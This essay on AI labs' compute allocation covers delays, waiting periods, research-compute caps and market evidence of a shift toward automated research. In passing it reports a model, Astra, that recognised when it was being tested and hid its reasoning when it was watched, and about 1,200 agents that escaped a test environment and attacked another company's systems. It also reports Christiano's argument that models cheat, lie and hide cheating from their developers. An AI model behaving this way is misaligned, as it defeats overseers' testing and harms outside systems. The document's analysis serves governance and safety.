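The delay is worth $2.2 trillion overall, but it leaves the careful lab worse off. A lab that cared only about its own prize would agree to the delay only if it reduced the lab's chance of winning by no more than 1.1 percentage points.

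The gap would remain even if the labs agreed to delay together. If both waited the same three months, each would keep its even chance. The lower risk would add $100 billion to each lab's expected gain, but at a 10 percent discount rate the wait would cost each about $110 billion. The labs would be nearly indifferent to a delay that saves everyone else $2 trillion, minus whatever people lose by getting better AI three months later. A lab's leaders would also suffer in a disaster, so they may care more about the risk than this calculation implies.

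Courts can make a lab pay for harm it causes, but they cannot collect more than the lab is worth. Anthropic's stock-market value of about $1.2 trillion would cover little more than 1 percent of a $100 trillion loss. Amodei wants safety regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is not enough on its own.

Labs and the public both have an interest in preventing failures that customers notice. Few companies would pay for an agent that exceeds its permissions. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Labs also have a commercial reason to protect their models from theft, since a thief could sell the same service without paying for the research.

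Caution can also help a lab hire. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It works best for a lab that is ahead, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Customers don't complain about a model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

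### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over those four years.

That was a fixed amount of compute, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI grew. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put the company's capacity in 2023 at about 0.2 gigawatts. A fifth of that is 40 megawatts, which would have been about 7 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and 2 percent a year later. The promise was larger if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and smaller if the company meant to spread one year's worth of that compute over four years.

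Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to getting the 20 percent. Half a dozen anonymous sources said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never set a clear way to calculate the amount. Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that month that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

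OpenAI's later safety measures have mostly been pauses and conditions on releasing models. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused Astra's training for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. A pause frees chips, but the lab can use them for other capability research.

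Rodriguez notes that since 2025 the company's safety framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed limits that all developers would observe until they could understand and monitor AI better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits might be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should take effect. A common limit would at least remove developers' fear of losing to a less careful rival.

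### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

The delay Amodei announced on November 30 moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training a model, from November to January. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. The delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because US labs are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, WPXI reports.

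Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants the law to make all frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

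The waiting period has a larger effect if a lab applies it to every new model:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one model, so they are not independent evidence.

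On the earlier assumptions about a $10 trillion prize, a lab that is sure of winning loses about $5 billion to $8 billion from a delay of two to three days, and almost $100 billion from a 37-day delay. If rivals do not wait, a lab could lose more by falling behind them.

Outsiders will struggle to confirm any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved the run, because a false statement about it in the prospectus would carry legal risk. Independent evaluators inside the company could check the dates if Anthropic showed them its training schedule.

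### Christiano's case for slowing down early

Paul Christiano wants labs to slow down much more than this. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In three lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself, he estimated that if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, there is about a 50% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them.

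In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that Mowshowitz summarizes, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if labs do not slow down. He put the risk of losing control in that year at well over 10 percent if they go ahead at full speed. He had recently changed his mind about the pace because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

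Christiano argues that training rewards high scores, and that models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. If AI research speeds up sharply, a lab could have systems it cannot control before its tests reveal the problem.

Once a lab has built a dangerous model, it may be too late to slow down safely, because the lab still has to keep the model secret and Christiano doubts that current security is strong enough. If a foreign government stole the model, the lab would face a rival with the same technology and perhaps less ability to handle it safely. Christiano therefore wants labs to pause work on better algorithms now and concentrate on security and alignment until they are ready to resume.

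That would move research compute to safety just when automated AI research is making capability work more valuable to labs. According to the two-lab calculation, no lab acting in its own interest would do this alone.

Christiano says his probabilities are subjective, because no quantitative model or comparable past event can supply them. His case for a pause depends heavily on them. If the three-month delay in the earlier example cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, it would save everyone else $200 billion instead of $2 trillion. Three months without better AI could cost them more than that. His point about the order of the work depends less on the probabilities, since weak security makes any later slowdown more dangerous even if the chance of needing one is small.

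Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks labs can build AI safely, expects great benefits and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would require slowing down for many years, longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research now to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

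### Limits on research compute

Tadepalli thinks research compute produced a large part of Anthropic's recent speed-up, so he argues for rules that restrict it. If he is right, such rules could slow progress even when AI labor is plentiful. In Greenblatt's formula, halving a lab's research compute slows the lab by 27 percent if its labor stays the same, and by half if its researchers are AI systems running on that compute.

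*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that a lab uses for capability research. In its illustration, which is not based on measurements, a lab uses 64 percent of its compute for this research and 19 percent to serve customers. A 15 percent cap would slow the lab to about half its pace if its labor stayed fixed, or to about a quarter if AI researchers ran on the same chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they would use to set up a more durable policy.

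A capped lab can use the chips it frees for customers or safety research. In another illustration, with a cap of about 20 percent, the share of computing power serving customers rises to 51 percent, and the share for research without capability benefits rises from 4 to 11 percent. The lab earns more in the short run than it would without the cap. If all labs face the same cap, each also has the same chance of winning in the contest model as before.

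A cap on the share of compute restricts research less as labs grow. If a lab's total compute triples every year, 15 percent of it will equal 64 percent of today's total after about 16 months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting effects.

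Enforcing either rule requires someone to know how a lab uses its chips. Larsen and Dean want labs to log every job, classify it, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a waiting period needs such records too, since a lab could otherwise use a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. The basic audit would not stop a determined cheat. In Dean and Larsen's longer version of the proposal, extra measures limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a lab with a cap of 15 percent could use 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the rules allow.

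Labs could also relabel capability research as safety research. Larsen and Dean would count any work with a capability benefit as capability research, which would leave less room for relabeling but could discourage useful safety work. Christiano's own research on learning from human feedback, for example, was meant to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made ChatGPT possible.

Many people at the labs want governments to prepare such tools. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. According to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, they believe no single company can realistically slow down alone. A private agreement between companies to slow down together might be illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an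 analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing legal exemptions give only partial protection.

A US law would not bind labs in China, and Amodei has said that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow US work. A slower US frontier gives them less to copy, as *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also argues. By these estimates, a cap that delayed US labs by a year might leave them a lead of one or two months, which is too small to rely on given how rough the estimates are. Even a larger lead might not be enough politically. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable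 Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

Slower research would also delay new medicines and other benefits of more capable AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the gains from slowing down outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. They would set danger thresholds in advance and shift resources away from the riskiest research only if AI crossed them. Semafor's *View* counters that today's AI could drive years of innovation and growth once the world has more data centers. A cap would support that growth by leaving more chips for customers, but it would not make up for the loss of discoveries that need a better model.

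### Preparation beyond alignment

Even AI that reliably follows its developers' wishes could make the transition go badly, for instance by helping a small group seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that alignment is not the only problem to solve. Some dangers, such as new weapons, could arrive before there is a superintelligence that people can trust to help with them. Some solutions are also possible only before superintelligence arrives. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but a country that already has superintelligence has little reason to agree.

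Human institutions would also have less time to react. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

Forethought wants governments and companies to spread data centers and chip production across democratic countries, keep advanced AI available to many parties, and start drafting rules on digital minds and property in space. Most of this requires lawyers, officials and diplomats more than chips, so it would add little to a lab's compute figures. An exception is AI that helps people make collective decisions or negotiate agreements, which Forethought wants widely used before the transition. A lab that ran such tools for governments would count the computing power they used as product compute.

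## What evidence would show that a shift is under way?

Dylan Patel thinks Anthropic's sales show that it was moving compute to research in mid-2026. He told Dwarkesh Patel in August that the company was adding more compute every month but no longer adding revenue as fast as it had earlier in the year. He concluded that a growing share of each new megawatt was going to research, which he called "self-evident", and said the shift had been going on for about three months.

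### What slower sales can show

A lab's revenue is the product of three numbers:

revenue = total compute × product share × revenue per unit of product compute

If revenue per unit of product compute stays the same and total compute grows faster than revenue, products' share of total compute must fall. Patel's conclusion depends on both conditions.

Anthropic's earlier figures show how much revenue per dollar of product compute can change. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, its revenue grew fourteenfold and its compute spending grew 3.8-fold, while the share of that spending that went to products fell from at most 49 percent to at most 34 percent. Revenue per dollar of product compute must therefore have grown about 5.3-fold. Anthropic moved compute toward research while its sales grew rapidly, so a shift doesn't have to slow sales.

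Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, after more than doubling in the second, according to Financial Express. Anthropic does not publish its total compute in megawatts, but Epoch AI found that OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If Anthropic's compute also triples every year, it grows by 32 percent a quarter. In that case, revenue per unit of total compute rose about 11 percent in the third quarter (1.47 divided by 1.32), and the share of compute used for products fell only if revenue per unit of product compute rose by more than that.

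The table shows what the product share would have been in the third quarter if it was 34 percent in the second.

| Change in revenue per unit of product compute | Product share in the third quarter |
|---|---|
| Down 10% | 42% |
| No change | 38% |
| Up 11% | 34% |
| Up 30% | 29% |
| Up 86% | 20% |

The bottom row repeats the second quarter's increase, assuming that compute grew 32 percent and the product share stayed constant in that quarter too. Patel's claim could be right by a wide margin, or the product share could have risen.

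Spending figures support him less than they first appear to. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts third-quarter compute costs at $9.9 billion, about 78 percent more than in the second quarter. If the amount of compute grew as fast as spending, the product share fell unless revenue per dollar of product compute dropped by at least 18 percent. But about half of the third-quarter spending was for expensive short-term capacity. If Anthropic had no such capacity in the second quarter and paid twice the usual price for it in the third, the amount of compute grew by only 33 percent, which brings the threshold back to about 10 percent.

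Sales also picked up again after Patel spoke. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose 14 percent in October, from $71 billion to $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). If total compute triples in a year, it grows by just under 10 percent a month, so the share used for products would have fallen in October only if revenue per unit of product compute rose more than 4 percent. October's $10 billion increase was also no slower than growth in the spring. Annualized quarterly revenue rose by about $9 billion a month between the first and second quarters and by $7 billion a month between the second and third.

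### Other reasons for the slowdown

Patel expects revenue per megawatt to stall or fall when labs hold back their best models, which he thought they were doing. If it stalled or fell at Anthropic in the third quarter, the share of the company's computing power that went to products probably rose.

Price cuts would have a similar effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1, released in September, cut the cost of typical work by about 25 percent compared with Fable 5 "while preserving our margins". If margins hold, the price of a task falls along with the compute it uses, and revenue per megawatt stays the same. With revenue per unit unchanged, the product share in the table rises to 38 percent. The September cuts came too late to explain most of the quarter, but they could matter more in the next one.

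Some large customers also bought less. The Financial Times reported that Meta and Microsoft had expanded their use of in-house AI tools, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. Dylan Patel mentioned a rumor that Meta had once provided as much as 10 percent of Anthropic's business. If a customer that size had left completely, Anthropic's 47 percent revenue growth would have been 57 percent without the loss. Anthropic also told investors that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue had come from distillation, in which developers train their own models on Claude's outputs, and that it had substantially reduced this in the third quarter.

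A widespread loss of customers fits the filing less well. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and the number spending at least $100,000 a year had grown from about 950 to 11,900. Both are yearly comparisons, so they could hide losses over the summer. Bloomberg Opinion (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which cheaper open-weight models accounted for more than a third of AI use at work, up from 23 percent a year before. This competition limits what Anthropic can charge even if no customers leave. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons.

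Anthropic said it expected to use more short-term capacity, which fits poorly with Understanding AI's suggestion that saturated demand might be the cause. A company with saturated demand has little commercial reason to pay extra for chips at short notice. It might want them for research, though, in which case Patel would be right for a different reason.

### Better signs than sales

Other evidence bears more directly on how a lab uses its chips, though every sign has an innocent explanation.

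| Sign of a shift toward research | What else could cause it | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers takes a falling share of compute costs | Research chips become more expensive | Auditors and readers of company filings |
| Usage limits tighten or prices rise while the lab's compute grows | Demand grows faster than expected | Customers |
| Researchers use a better model for months before customers get it | Safety testing or regulation | Evaluators inside the lab |
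| The lab pays more for chips than customers would bring in | A rush to keep customers who are waiting | Cloud companies and analysts of chip rents |
| Models improve faster | Better methods, or AI doing more of the research | The lab's staff and evaluators |

Filed costs are the best of these signs because companies face penalties for misreporting them. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The same share of third-quarter compute spending would be about $2.7 billion. A cost of revenue well below that would support Patel, and one well above it would count against him. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, it must publish results every quarter.

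Spending can still misrepresent how a lab divides its chips if it pays different prices for them. If a lab has 100 equal chips and pays twice as much for the 30 that serve customers because it rented them in a hurry, products take 46 percent of its chip spending but only 30 percent of its chips. Filings also cover few labs. Epoch AI could break down total spending at only three companies, and for Anthropic it could not separate salaries from other costs. OpenAI's own stock market listing could add another lab in 2027, but Alphabet and Meta don't have to publish separate compute accounts for their AI labs.

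Recent price changes are mild evidence against a sharp shift. OpenAI cut the prices of its lower-cost models, said that usage had gone up as a result, and told investors that more cuts were possible, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A lab that wanted to take chips away from customers would be unlikely to try to attract more use, though it might do both if each answer took little enough computing power to produce.

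The gap between internal and released models is also ambiguous evidence of a shift. Dylan Patel said in August that the best model in the world had trained in February, and that OpenAI was not letting most of its own staff use Astra. When researchers have to wait along with customers, safety or regulation is a more likely cause than a plan to favor research. It would be much stronger evidence if a lab gave its researchers the model immediately and made customers wait six months.

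High rents are evidence of a shift only when they exceed what the chips could earn from customers. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX roughly $25 million a megawatt, while its average megawatt of product compute brought in about $57 million after partner fees. Sales alone could therefore justify the deal, unless Anthropic's last megawatt earned less than half the average. In his July post, Dwarkesh Patel calculated that a chip able to do a human software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the market price at the time. Rents at that level would show that AI had become very valuable, but customer demand could be the cause. For now rents are falling, and in late November SpaceX was asking 20 to 35 percent less for small clusters.

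Faster research, such as the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, mainly shows that compute has become more useful in research, which gives a lab a reason to shift chips there. The faster pace cannot show that the lab has shifted them, because total compute, AI labor and better methods also affect it.

### What *AI 2027* expected

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional lab called OpenBrain automates its own research. In the accompanying compute forecast, leading labs devote a smaller share of their compute to pretraining and outside users by 2027, and a larger share to synthetic data and automated research. They still run a lot of inference, but less of it serves the public. Sixteen months later, Dylan Patel made almost the same prediction, saying that most compute would go to running models for training instead of for revenue.

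Anthropic has moved in the direction the scenario expected. OpenAI seems to have moved the other way in 2025, when its research share fell from 74 percent to between 50 and 62 percent, depending on the source. With one lab on each side, the forecast about leading labs in general has a poor record so far, though it covers another year.

The forecast of scale looks better. It put the leading lab at 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its computing power two years in a row. Tripling it each year would bring OpenAI to 16 million by the end of 2027, and continuing to quadruple it would bring the total to 28 million.

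In the scenario, OpenBrain also keeps its second-generation agent in-house, largely because it is so useful for AI research. Real labs held models back in 2026 too, but they mostly cited safety. Either motive can lead to the same visible decision, so withholding a model is weak evidence that a lab shares OpenBrain's motive.

### The test from interest rates

Investors who expect superintelligence soon should demand higher interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed this test in a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know). People who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save, and people who expect it to kill everyone have even less, so both groups would lend only at a high rate. Long-term interest rates after inflation were low when the essay appeared, so the three economists concluded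 that investors did not expect either outcome within about 30 years.

Interest rates may be a better signal than share prices, because they should rise whether AI turns out well or badly, while faster growth could move share prices either way.

The more likely investors think a boom is, the more rates should rise. In the asset-pricing model with p at 2 percent and c at 1, investors want a return of 4 percent when the economy grows by 2 percent a year, and 32 percent when it grows by 30. The table assumes that growth may jump from 2 to 30 percent in five years. It gives the yearly rate, after inflation, on a bond that makes a single payment at the end of its term.

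| Chance of the boom | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Certain | 18% | 27% |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth barely raises the 30-year interest rate. A 30-year bond keeps its full value in the other 90 percent of cases, so its price falls by only a tenth, and that loss is spread over 30 years. Ordinary changes in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide a rise that small. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think a boom is likely, but not that they rule it out.

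Critics also doubt that enough investors have thought about superintelligence to move the bond market, or that those who have can profit from a bet that may take decades to pay off. Chow and his co-authors answered that anyone who disagrees with the market can borrow cheaply and spend the money now, and so benefit even if everyone later dies. But few people can borrow enough to affect world interest rates.

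Interest rates could even fall if people fear becoming poorer. Someone who expects to end up poorer, like the typical investor in Chen's model, would save more today and accept a lower return.

Interest rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Business Standard described rates as rising in October 2026, and Bloomberg Opinion reported that borrowing for AI infrastructure was already affecting the bond market. The two Patels discussed spending on data centers and power plants that could approach $10 trillion a year by the end of 2030, close to a tenth of the world economy. Borrowing on that scale would raise rates even if lenders expected AI to be only useful software.

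One simple check is the yield on Anthropic's own junior debt, which is about 8.5 percent, including compensation for inflation and for the risk that the company fails. Lenders would demand a much higher yield if they were sure of 30 percent growth before the debt fell due.

Share prices don't suggest a strong belief in superintelligence either. Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, counting all the shares it may still have to issue. Even if none of that value came from its present business, it would be only 18 percent of a $10 trillion prize for superintelligence. It is also about nine times the revenue Anthropic forecasts for 2028, which investors might pay for ordinary fast growth.

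That price followed sales and the general market. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion in early October, then lowered their estimate to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and lowered it again when technology shares dropped. The Nasdaq fell more than 11 percent between early October and Anthropic's debut, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). METR reported the doubling of Anthropic's research pace around the same time, but the estimates did not visibly rise.

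All of this is evidence about investors. A lab's leaders may expect a transition that their lenders do not, in which case they can borrow for research on terms they consider cheap. A shift could therefore be under way inside the labs even while markets are calm.

### Why a lab moved its compute

If Anthropic's next filings show a clear fall in the share of computing going to products, its leaders may have come to value research more. Or they may have wanted more research all along and only now be able to pay for it, or customer demand may have stopped growing.

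If demand for a lab's products had run out, the lab would probably loosen its usage limits, cut prices and stop renting chips on expensive short-term contracts. Anthropic has cut prices but plans to rent more chips this way, so the evidence is mixed.

A rise during 2025 in the share of Anthropic's computing power used for research could mean only that the company had become able to afford a split it had always wanted. Anthropic now has large savings, so a further rise in 2027 would be harder to explain that way, although its large purchase commitments could leave it short of money again.

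A fall in revenue per megawatt would be a useful test. A lab that needs sales to pay its bills would have to move chips back to serving customers. A lab with plenty of money would move them to research, because each chip used for products would earn less. Such a fall could happen without anyone planning it if labs keep cutting prices faster than they cut costs.

Anthropic plausibly cut back on distillation to protect its lead. It gave up part of a business worth 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, turning away customers who were using Claude to train their own models. But a lab that cared only about next year's sales would also want to protect its lead, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic was thinking about superintelligence. Its statement to investors that it will lose to rivals unless AI learns to improve AI doesn't show this either. The statement explains why Anthropic does research,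 but the company was also selling shares at the time.

### What would count against a shift

Contrary to Dylan Patel, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) thinks the share of Anthropic's compute that earns money should increase as demand for frontier training stabilizes, while the company's total compute doubles and triples in 2027 and 2028. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in July that the share of compute used for inference had been rising, and that a lab that spends most of its compute on inference is "kind of declaring that AI progress has stalled".

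Patel's account would look doubtful if serving customers took well over 27 percent of Anthropic's compute costs for several quarters, while the company had ample cash and research chips cost no less than before. A return to 44 percent, the upper limit for early 2025, would reverse the whole shift. Dividends or share buybacks would also be evidence against his account, since he predicts that labs will spend their growing profits on research instead. So would a lab renting out good chips that its own researchers could have used, unless it did so to pay for more research later.

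Some reversals would be weak evidence of what leaders want. A legal cap on research compute would shift chips to serving customers even at a lab that expected superintelligence within a year. A voluntary safety pause could do the same for a few months. Slow research by itself would also be weak evidence, because a lab could put most of its compute into experiments that fail.

### What people inside the labs could measure

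Outsiders could settle much of this question if labs published chip-hours by purpose. A useful report would separate paying customers, free users, final training runs, experiments, synthetic data, and agents working for the lab's own staff. It would use the same definitions every quarter and weight chips by their speed. Anthropic has published the share of research compute that went to safety in a sample week, so it evidently keeps records from which it could calculate the rest. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't disclose how the company decides the split between research, training and customers.

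Embedded evaluators could check such figures. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Staff with that access could compare the published shares with records of the jobs run on the chips. They could also find out how long researchers had a new model before customers did, and when the researchers first used it. The same access could show whether managers took chips from products or just gave research most of the new ones.

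Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment to keep its methods from rivals, but a quarterly percentage would reveal much less than a training method, so confidentiality need not prevent labs from publishing one. Competitors would still learn something about a lab's strategy from it, which is a reason to require it of every lab at once. Lifland, Larsen and Dean want to make records of compute use compulsory so that limits on research can be enforced, but the same records would show whether labs were shifting compute even if no government set a limit.

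Intent would be the hardest thing to record. A log can show that a lab used 10,000 chips for a week to test a new training method, but that method may end up in a cheaper chatbot, an automated researcher or both. If evaluators could read the budget proposals for those experiments, they would see what managers expected to gain and any sales they had decided to forgo.
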